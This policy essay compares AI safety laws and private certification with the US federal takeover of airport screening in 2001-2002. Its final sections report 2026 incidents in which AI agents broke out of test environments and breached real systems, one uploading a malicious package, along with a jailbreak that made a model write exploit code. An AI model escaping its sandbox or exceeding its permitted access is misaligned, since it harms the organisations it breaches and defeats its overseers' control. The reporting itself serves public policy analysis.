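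Illinois has gone further than California and New York on outside checks. On 6 July 2026 its governor signed a law that makes it the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a developer that made weak promises could pass by keeping them. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to securities law, under which a company must disclose its position and investors judge for themselves.

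SB 53 leaves more to AI developers than the FAA left to airlines before 2001. The FAA set the minimum standards and tested the checkpoints itself, whereas under SB 53 the developer sets the standard and runs the test. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), defends this division of labour because companies hold much of the technical expertise and acting too early could entrench bad policy. The report's approach depends on government being able to verify what companies claim, and it calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

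These state laws may not last in their present form. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed a federal law in June 2026 that would override the state laws but copy their main provisions. The proposal would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. A bipartisan House draft from the same week would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

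### The argument over delegation

Protecting people from weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks is among a state's most basic duties. If private companies now judge whether a new product makes such attacks easier, they are arguably doing the state's work, which governments have left to them. Governments never formally delegated this work, but they lacked the staff to do it, relied on the companies' own practices, and then began to write those practices into law.

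AI safety frameworks have developed in much the same way as airport screening, which began as a voluntary program and became a legal requirement. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, leading AI companies promised to manage severe risks, and California made safety frameworks mandatory from 2026. Legislators in California and New York recorded that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that voluntary reporting was inconsistent.

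The opposing view is that the state delegated nothing. Developers built these models for their own purposes, and they test them as a carmaker tests brakes. The law can require a carmaker to test brakes without making it an agent of the state. California's legislature used similar language when it wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. If this view is right, the state has nothing to take back, so imposing compulsory tests would be regulation and acquiring a developer would be nationalization.

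"Taking back" suggests that the state has a prior claim to the work and perhaps some knowledge of how to do it. A government that wanted to take over training AI models would have neither, so it would have to justify a new power and build or buy the capacity to use it.

A government can delegate a function it has never performed. The federal government had never run the airport checkpoints before 2001, but screening was a delegated function because the law assigned it to airlines. Governments had never evaluated frontier models before companies did, but California and the EU now assign risk assessment to developers in a similar way. On a literal reading of the definition, safety evaluation has therefore become a delegated function in those places.

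That reading is too broad, because it would also cover a carmaker's brake tests and most other regulated work. A narrower test is whether the danger comes from other people or from the company's own product. Airlines searched passengers for weapons. Developers do something comparable when they test whether a customer could use a model to build a weapon, or monitor requests for signs that someone is trying. When they test whether a model might evade their control, they are checking their own product for a defect. The airport comparison is therefore stronger for misuse than for loss of control, although safety evaluations and SB 53 cover both.

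Training a frontier model is not a delegated function, since no law requires anyone to do it. Releasing one is a commercial decision that most governments have chosen not to restrict, and the developer does not make it on the state's behalf.

### Developers own the product they test

The quality-shading model, in which a contractor keeps what it saves by cutting quality and bears none of the harm, fits AI developers imperfectly. Screening companies sold a low-margin service to airlines and did not own the aircraft or sell the tickets, whereas a developer tests a product it owns and hopes to sell. If its AI model causes a disaster, the developer may lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has more reason than a screening company to care about quality.

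But an AI developer also has a conflict of interest that screening companies lacked. An alarming test result can delay a product worth far more than the cost of the test, which gives the developer a reason to choose easy tests or interpret unclear results favourably. Paying testers more, an obvious remedy at airports, would not reduce this conflict. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led work on the risk-mitigation part of the EU's code, objects that companies should not "grade their own homework".

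The AI developer corresponds to the airline, and an outside evaluator it hires corresponds to the screening company. Illinois law could create a similar market in 2028, when developers will have to hire their own auditors. The law would add an independent check, but if developers choose auditors for low prices or leniency, the auditors may face the same pressure to cut corners as the firms that staffed airport checkpoints.

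### Whether quality shading is visible

The public evidence suggests that safety testing is uneven, but it does not show that developers are cutting costs at the expense of quality. The 2025 AI Safety Index, cited by CSIS and produced by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organization, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. In another tracker of how well companies kept the Seoul commitments, only Anthropic did relatively well, with a B–.

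These grades describe one period, before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show a decline. They also depend partly on what companies chose to report, and a developer may run tests that it keeps secret. For airports, the same agency measured detection rates in 1978 and 1987. No comparable public series exists for frontier models, and one would be hard to build because the models and the tests change from year to year.

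A developer can also lower its standards openly by rewriting its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The case for this is that a pause by one company leaves its competitors free to continue, so the world may be no safer and the more cautious company loses its influence over the technology. The case against is that a safety commitment matters most when competition makes it hard to keep. A promise that a company can withdraw at that point offers the public little protection, and each withdrawal makes it easier for competitors to do the same.

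Airport contractors that shaded quality cut costs under rules somebody else had written, whereas AI developers write their own frameworks. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public can therefore see the change, but the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. Fines may even encourage developers to promise less, because New York will be able to fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, and a less demanding framework is easier to follow.

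### Private certifiers under public supervision

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025), an American policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argued for leaving most of this work to private organizations. Dean Ball accepts that the riskiest developers need oversight but opposes giving the job to a single government regulator. Regulated companies often capture their regulator because it depends on their expertise. Ball worries at least as much about other interest groups. Professions threatened by AI could lobby a central regulator to slow AI down, for example by requiring a licensed human to review its output.

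He also doubts that government could do the work well. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress may not fund them, he argues, citing the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Companies may hesitate to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them. He concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes had recruited capable experts despite the limits of government hiring.

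Under his alternative, a public commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit it every year and certify it if it met the standards. In return, the developer would be protected from tort lawsuits (civil claims for injury or damage) over harm that its customers caused by misusing a model. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if its certifier found that it had broken the rules. It would also stay liable if a model escaped during testing and defrauded people.

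Ball defends the legal protection by comparing AI to other basic technologies. People who lose money to telephone fraud, for example, cannot sue the telephone company. He argues that lawsuits over misuse would let judges and juries who lack expertise set safety standards for AI one accident at a time.

When certifiers compete, developers may choose the most lenient one. Ball proposes to deter this with collective punishment. If a certifier neglects its duties, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified immediately loses its legal protection. Suppose companies A and B both use a lax certifier, and B's model causes a disaster. If the certifier loses its licence, A loses its protection too, so A has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

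The threat works only if companies believe that the commission would carry it out. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct. A commission might well hesitate to expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once, especially if they had all chosen the same certifier. It would also have to notice that a certifier was lax before a disaster happened. Ball suggests that lawmakers could later judge certifiers by the number of harmful incidents, but that is a poor guide when disasters are rare. In the 1990s, American officials and airlines concluded from the near-absence of hijackings that screening worked.

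The scheme is also voluntary, so a developer could stay out and risk lawsuits. The FAA's unfinished certification rule would have been compulsory and tied to a detection standard. Ball lets the private bodies choose the standards because he expects AI to change how regulators work and wants them to experiment. His proposal is more flexible than the FAA's plan, but the public would have less to measure.

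It would also make certification a delegated function, because certifiers would get their authority from a public commission that could withdraw it. If the government later gave the work to its own employees, it would be taking back a power it had deliberately delegated.

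## How the federal government took over airport screening, 2001 to 2002

Congress made airport screening a federal task 69 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) a year to put federal screeners in almost every commercial airport. TSA met the deadline, but it began with only 12 employees, so it paid contractors to recruit and train the screeners who would replace the old contract workers. The main recruitment contract cost about seven times its original ceiling.

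### How a shock can change policy

GAO had recommended standards for screeners in 1987, so poor performance alone cannot explain why the takeover came in 2001. Several theories of policy change offer explanations of the role a crisis plays.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams. In the first, officials come to see certain conditions as problems. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. In the third, elections and public moods change what politicians will support. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens briefly, which gives advocates with a finished proposal a large advantage. The proposal to put federal officers at airports was already old by 2001. The Senate had passed a version in 1972, although those officers would have stood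 behind the checkpoints rather than run them.

Critics reply that the streams are not really separate, because people who favour a remedy tend to describe the problem to suit it. In 2001, supporters of federal screeners blamed profit-driven contractors, while supporters of contracting wanted stricter standards and supervision. If the streams shape each other, saying that a window opened may mean little more than that policy changed.

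Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. After such an event, the groups that usually dominate an issue cannot keep it quiet, and their opponents can cite the event as proof that existing policy has failed. Before 2001, the FAA would not change who was responsible for screening without a consensus in the industry. After the attacks, the industry could no longer block a change by withholding its agreement.

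But attention does not guarantee a change in policy. The crash of TWA flight 800 in 1996 also put aviation security on the agenda, yet five years later the FAA had still not finished the certification rule that Congress ordered after the crash. Birkland does not claim that every focusing event changes policy, so the different outcome in 2001 needs another explanation.

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government expands in a crisis, when the public demands action and worries less about cost, and later shrinks only part of the way back. By then a new agency has staff and clients who defend it, and people have become used to its powers. On this view, a federal screening workforce would be hard to disband even if the threat faded.

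It is hard to know how large government would have been without the crisis. States have also grown in peacetime, as populations aged and incomes rose. Some emergency powers end, as when the United States dropped most of its wartime price controls soon after the Second World War. TSA's survival fits Higgs's theory, but the agency may have survived simply because the threat persisted and voters liked the new arrangement.

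### Sixty-nine days of bargaining

Members of both parties soon agreed that the federal government had to do more. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* attributes this consensus to the scale of the attack and to years of failed attempts to improve screening. Doing more did not necessarily require the government to employ the screeners itself.

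On 20 September, Duane Woerth, president of the main pilots' union, told a U.S. Senate committee that screening was poor because airlines had hired the lowest bidder. He still proposed giving the work to a corporation, but one that was well run and chosen for its competence. Another witness reported that in a joint test with the FAA, screeners in one foreign country had found more than twice as many test objects as American screeners. This result suggested that American screening could improve a great deal, but it did not show who should employ the screeners.

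The Bush administration wanted to keep contractors as an option. Its draft, published in Government Executive's *Bush draft airport security proposal* (2001), would have let the transportation secretary choose contractors for an airport after 18 months if they would provide at least as much security as federal employees. The White House warned that a purely federal workforce would create "insurmountable transitional difficulties" and might ground the aviation system.

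On 11 October 2001, the Senate voted 100 to 0 for a bill to make screeners federal employees under the attorney general. The House rejected the Senate's approach by 218 votes to 214, then passed a different bill on 1 November. The House bill required uniformed federal supervisors at checkpoints but let the head of a new agency decide who would employ the screeners. Most of the bill's supporters wanted contractors.

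Supporters of federal screeners argued that supervision alone would not fix a system that had already failed, and that federal officers would do more to bring passengers back. Opponents expected a bureaucracy that would cost more and might perform no better. They also thought civil service rules would make it harder to dismiss bad screeners.

| Issue | Senate bill | House bill | ATSA |
|---|---|---|---|
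| Employer of the screeners | Federal government | Agency head could choose contractors | Federal government, except at five pilot airports |
| Department in charge | Justice | Transportation, through a new agency | Transportation, through TSA |
| Main security fee | Airlines pay $2.50 per passenger boarding | Passengers pay up to $2.50 per one-way trip | Passengers pay $2.50 per boarding, up to $5 per one-way trip |

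The final law, ATSA, followed the Senate on who would employ the screeners and the House on which department would be in charge. It addressed the worry about dismissals by letting TSA fire screeners at will, and screeners could not strike. Senate Republican leader Trent Lott put together the compromise on contractors, according to the Southeast Missourian. Five airports of different sizes could volunteer to test private screening, and other airports could later apply to leave the federal system.

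Under the U.S. Congress' *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001), TSA would remain in charge even at airports that returned to private screeners. It would hold the contract and supervise the work, and could approve a company only if it would provide at least as much security as federal screeners. The company also had to match federal pay and benefits, so it could not save money through low wages, the most obvious form of quality shading before 2001. Norman Mineta, the transportation secretary, doubted that the option would attract many airports, and most did keep federal screeners.

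On 16 November the Senate approved the compromise unanimously and the House approved it by 410 to 9 (PBS, 2001). Bush had preferred the House bill but, according to Police Magazine, had signalled that he would sign whatever Congress sent him. He signed the law on 19 November.

These votes suggest that the attacks made some federal action almost certain but did not determine its form. If three House members had switched sides on 1 November, Congress would probably have passed a law with no pilot airports and no opt-out. If Bush had been willing to use his veto, contractors might have kept most of the work under federal supervision. A comparable shock involving AI could also leave open the choice between public evaluators and supervised private ones.

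### Why the airlines did not resist

The airlines had run screening since 1973, but they barely lobbied on the bill that transferred it to the federal government. Ed Merlis of the Air Transport Association, which represented the major airlines, explained why in a November 2002 interview recorded in an *Advocate Summary*. He said the industry had spent 27 years asking the government to take over screening, because airlines could not gather intelligence or act as police. He also said the industry had "no credibility" by autumn 2001, and he thought Congress would do the opposite of whatever the airlines recommended.

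Merlis had an interest in making the airlines' position look consistent. But The Nation's *Boodle & Airline Security* reports that the association had fought any federal takeover because its members did not want to pay more or frighten passengers with longer queues. Both accounts could be partly true, since airlines might have wanted to hand over the responsibility without paying for something better. After the attacks, according to FlightGlobal's *Country's Air Transport Association wants the screening process to be nationalised*, the association did urge the FAA to seriously consider nationalizing screening, which would have meant a federal workforce, not state ownership of the screening companies.

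By the time Congress debated screening, it had already dealt with the airlines' most urgent problem, which was running out of money. A rescue law of 22 September gave them $5 billion in cash and made $10 billion in federal credit available. It passed the Senate by 96 to 1 and the House by 356 to 54 (Eno Center for Transportation, 2001).

The U.S. Congress' *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001) set aside most of its cash, $4.5 billion, for passenger airlines. Each airline could claim its documented losses, up to a share of that sum equal to its share of the industry's seating capacity in August 2001. Airlines that wanted credit had to freeze the pay of employees who had earned more than $300,000 the year before, unless a union had negotiated that pay. The government could ask for stock or options in return, so the law allowed for a small amount of state ownership.

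The law also limited what American and United, whose aircraft the hijackers had used, could owe for death and damage on the ground, and it set up a fund to compensate victims. For any terrorist attack in the following 180 days, the transportation secretary could cap an airline's liability to third parties at $100 million, and the government would pay the rest. A commentary on FindLaw called the law one of the largest changes to civil liability that the federal government had ever imposed on the states.

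Insurers also cancelled the airlines' cover for war and hijacking soon after the attacks, and airlines could not fly without it. The rescue law let the government insure domestic flights. Merlis recalled that the industry had paid less than $20 million a year for this cover before the attacks, and that private insurers later offered it for $1.4 billion.

In November, ATSA extended the liability limits to aircraft manufacturers, airports, New York City and the owners of the World Trade Center. It left out the security companies, which faced lawsuits over the attacks without this protection while losing most of their screening business. By the end of autumn, the airlines had received cash and insurance and had less responsibility for future checkpoint failures, so they had little reason to defend the old system.

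### Who paid for federal screening

Passengers began paying the $2.50 fee on 1 February 2002. If the fee did not cover the cost of screening, TSA could also charge the airlines, but their combined charges could not exceed what they had spent on screening in 2000. Until 2004, each airline's charge was also limited to what it had spent in 2000, so an airline that had bought cheaper screening that year would have a lower limit.

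By a rough calculation, 2 million people a day paying $2.50 each would bring in about $1.8 billion a year. During the debate, the FAA had estimated that 28,000 federal screeners would cost about the same amount. But the Transportation Department's inspector general testified that by April 2002 TSA's projected costs had risen from $2.4 billion to $6.8 billion in six months.

The airlines could not have closed such a gap under the cap. If all 18,000 screeners in 2000 had worked full time at $6 an hour, their wages would have totaled only about $225 million a year. Supervisors and equipment would have added to that, but taxpayers clearly had to pay much of the remaining cost. The airlines wanted taxpayers to pay more. Hallett (2002), the president of the airlines' association, argued that general taxes should fund aviation security because it was part of national security.

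Airlines also remained responsible for matching bags to passengers, checking that cargo came from known shippers and running the computer system that selected passengers for extra screening. Merlis complained that the government then assigned them further tasks, such as screening catering supplies, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. He argued that if the government wanted airlines to act as its contractors, it should pay them.

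### The same screeners under federal supervision

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over aviation security from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 17 February 2002 and replaced the airlines as the buyer of screening the same day. According to TSA's *Assumption of Civil Aviation Security Functions and Responsibilities Under Chapter 449* (2002), existing FAA rules stayed in force. TSA contracted directly with the private screening companies and reimbursed airlines that did their own screening.

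Passengers would not have noticed when the federal government took over the airlines' contracts with security companies. Reuters reported that the change involved more than 60 companies at more than 420 airports, and that some of the companies would earn more than the airlines had paid them. The FAA lent hundreds of staff to supervise at the airports. TSA planned to replace Argenbright at every airport within about six weeks, although the company held about 40 percent of the domestic market.

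To meet the February deadline, the FAA signed contracts on TSA's behalf before agreeing with the contractors on final rates. The contractors were to charge their costs plus a profit. The government planned to negotiate the rates by May but still had not done so in July, and auditors found weak controls on what the contractors could bill.

For up to nine months, private screeners worked under federal supervision, an arrangement close to what the House had wanted. It was a poor test of that system because the companies knew they would soon lose the work, and most screeners faced either a demanding federal selection process or the loss of their jobs.

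### Hiring a federal workforce

Nobody had settled how many screeners TSA needed. The FAA's estimate of 28,000 was for a smaller job than Congress eventually assigned, because ATSA also required explosive detection systems for all checked luggage by the end of 2002. Recommendations from later staffing models ranged from 60,000 to 90,000 people, and planners had to weigh adding staff against adding machines at each airport.

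TSA first had to define the screener's job. Specialists wrote job descriptions and tests in a month, which would usually take a public body about six months, according to Government Executive's *Security Sweep* (2003). From late March, a travelling team of newly hired screeners trained at the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City, then prepared other recruits at one airport after another, starting with Baltimore/Washington. Hiring was slow at first. GAO's *TSA Faces Challenges* (2002) reported that by 13 July TSA had hired only 2,475 of the 33,000 passenger screeners it then planned to have by November.

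Recruitment eventually drew 1.7 million applications. About 419,000 people qualified for a full assessment, and 328,000 completed it. The assessment included tests of English and X-ray image recognition, a medical examination and repeated lifting of boxes. About 129,000 people passed, and TSA put some of them in a reserve to fill later vacancies.

| | Private screening, about 2000 | Federal screening, end of 2002 |
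|---|---|---|
| Screeners | About 18,000 | About 56,000, including baggage screeners |
| Starting pay | $5.15 to $6.25 an hour at some large airports | About $11.35 an hour |
| Classroom training | 12 hours | 44 hours |
| Training on the job | 40 hours | 65 hours |

Citizens Against Government Waste (2005), a campaign group that opposed TSA's spending, put a federal screener's first-year salary at $23,600. For full-time work, that is about twice the hourly rate many private screeners had earned. Federal screeners' training slightly exceeded the legal minimum of 40 hours in class and 60 on the job.

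ATSA required all federal screeners, and the private screeners at the pilot airports, to be US citizens, so experienced screeners who were not citizens could not stay on even at the pilot airports. Citizenship has little bearing on how well somebody reads an X-ray image, and permanent residents could serve in the armed forces, though the rule may have reassured passengers. Gale Rossides, the TSA official who directed the training, said that only 15 percent of contract screeners passed the agency's selection process. That pass rate shows that TSA set a higher standard for entry, but it does not measure how much better the new recruits were at finding weapons.

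On 18 November 2002 officials announced that they had met the next day's deadline for passenger screeners. They had hired more than 44,000 employees for 429 airports, according to Government Executive's *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them* (2002). TSA's later official history, *How We Began*, maintains that the agency met all its initial deadlines.

It is less clear whether TSA complied with the law on checked bags. At the end of 2002 it was using explosives detection equipment on about 90 percent of them, according to GAO. The law allowed other methods where machines were unavailable, including searches by hand or by dogs, and in November 2002 Congress let TSA give some airports more time. TSA could therefore claim to have complied even though its machines did not yet screen every bag.

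### The contract that grew from $104 million to $741 million

On 18 January 2002, TSA asked companies to bid to recruit its workforce, but could only suggest that they plan for between 28,000 and 50,000 screeners or more. It chose NCS Pearson, a testing and recruitment company. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls Over the Screener Recruitment* (2005), Pearson offered to hire 30,000 people in 32 weeks through its existing offices for $104 million, and expected to assess only about 35,000 applicants.

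The contract of 25 February paid Pearson for hours worked and other costs rather than a fixed price. TSA had little choice, because no company could sensibly offer a fixed price without knowing how many people to hire. But such a contract creates the opposite incentive to quality shading, because Pearson gained little from saving money that TSA would otherwise reimburse. TSA therefore had to watch the costs closely, but its one contracting officer was also responsible for many other large contracts.

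Within a month TSA changed the plan. It wanted applicants to complete all their tests in one day, within two hours' drive of their local airport, so it told Pearson to open temporary assessment centres instead of using the company's own offices. Pearson eventually set up about 150, many in hotels. The inspector general found no analysis of what this would cost. Officials later said Pearson had failed to attract enough candidates to its own centres while hiring for Baltimore/Washington, according to The Vindicator's *Contract to hire screeners adds $343 million, but why?*. But internal documents conflicted with their accounts of the decision.

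Pearson did not receive the airport schedule until 14 June, which left about 13 weeks for most of the recruitment. TSA kept changing the schedule and the number of screeners at each airport, sometimes leaving the company only a few days to find a site. One centre, at a resort in Telluride, Colorado, cost about $1.7 million and produced 51 screeners for five small airports. Pearson chose the resort because it had enough space and a fast data connection and was available for long enough.

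TSA knew by April that the contract might cost as much as $542 million. In July Pearson warned that it was working without any guarantee of payment, and program managers told it to carry on. TSA formally approved the larger job only on 6 September, when it raised the contract's ceiling to $154 million. By the end of that month TSA needed at least another $200 million to cover what Pearson had already spent.

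The final cost of $741 million was about $13,000 for each of the 56,267 screeners hired by the end of 2002. Much of the increase came from Pearson assessing more than nine times as many people as it had expected. The inspector general could not say how much TSA would have saved by keeping the original plan, but concluded that poor planning and management had added to the cost. Pearson's president, Mac Curtis, defended the work in Washington Technology's *TSA screener work hits $700M* (2003), saying that "there was no blueprint for this" and that the deadlines could not move.

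Government auditors questioned $298 million of the expenses because the records did not properly support them. This did not prove that Pearson had wasted or stolen the money, and the auditors lacked the evidence to reach an overall opinion. In December 2004 TSA settled for the $741 million ceiling, $144 million less than Pearson had billed. The company paid back $5.6 million in 2008 to resolve allegations that it had overcharged for subcontractors' labour, according to Washington Technology's *NCS Pearson to refund government for TSA overcharges* (2008).

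On top of recruitment, training had cost $200 million by December 2002, and sending trainers and new screeners to the airports cost hundreds of millions more. Lockheed Martin ran both operations, with a temporary faculty of about 1,000 people that included its own staff, academics and former federal employees.

In January 2003 Pearson lost the next recruitment contract to CPS, a Californian public agency that hires staff for other governments. TSA also built up its ability to manage contractors, and by January 2005 it had 73 contracting staff.

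## How governments responded to AI incidents in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. The White House responded with a voluntary accord, and by early December Congress had passed no law on frontier models. The strongest federal action of the year was an order in June that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, but that order had a different cause.

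### Models that entered real systems

In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

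In July OpenAI disclosed a different case, the first the public heard of, in which several models had escaped what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

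Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. In August, Meta confirmed a similar break-in, according to CNN. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

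None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone. The delays in disclosure may matter more for policy than the direct damage, because a government cannot respond to a breach it has not heard about. California requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days, but those reports go to Californian officials, so the rule would not have solved Australia's problem even if it covered such a case.

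### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organizations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the release trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release.

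At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to Reuters' account of the letter, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The general fear had some basis, since a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to spy on about 30 organizations, with the agent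 doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

The immediate trigger was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was no great danger. The company gave the same task to older and weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, keeping foreigners from using Fable 5 did little to deny them this particular ability.

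Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, and the government did not publish its own evidence. In July a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He added that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the department's testing unit. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the case for an emergency order looks weak, although officials may have worried more about what a better jailbreak would unlock than about this one.

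### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach foreign military intelligence.

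Neither power fits a model that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that authority. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national.

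The department could have argued that each answer a model gives to a foreign user is an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers this theory but notes that the letter targeted the models and never mentioned individual answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the case was still pending when the department lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them.

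Kessler told the committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Ordinary applications for export licences, however, also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. A Republican member asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

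### What Anthropic agreed to

The department relented in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter described by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick set out what Anthropic had agreed to do:

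- look for security risks and deal with them before they cause harm;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic published broader commitments of its own to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, assign technical staff to work with them, and supply computing power for their research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

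The US government gained early access to one company's future models by restricting its current ones. It had much less leverage over other developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for testing models before release. Ami Bera, a Democrat on the House committee, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal.

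The order was state regulation and, unlike the federal takeover of airport screening, did not transfer any of Anthropic's work to public employees. Anthropic wanted the government to have this kind of power, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. The airlines likewise said afterwards that they had long wanted the takeover of screening.

### Effects abroad

Britain asked for an exemption from the order, and the United States refused. At that week's G7 summit in France, President Emmanuel Macron warned that his side would not buy models that Washington could turn off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for broad access to American models. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter arguing that the order deprived defenders of their best tools while Chinese models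 kept improving.

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes French, Finnish and German politicians who took the shutdown as proof that Europe needed its own AI. But the European Commission had published its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order, so the shutdown strengthened an existing policy. The plan aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, doubts that a race is worth the cost if Europe's models would be only a few percentage points worse, and favours smaller, more efficient models.

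In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, a close ally, still paid for its own system, Galileo. If the comparison holds, even a brief shutdown could have lasting effects, because allies would prepare for another.

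A US agency with the power to block frontier models would affect users in most of the world, and foreign governments would have no vote on its decisions. Airport screening is a poor guide to this problem, because hospitals in London did not lose a service when Congress changed who searched passengers at US airports.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported speculation that the administration had singled out Anthropic because of an earlier dispute. The Defense Department had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

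In March, after months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Trump banned the company throughout the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost sales.

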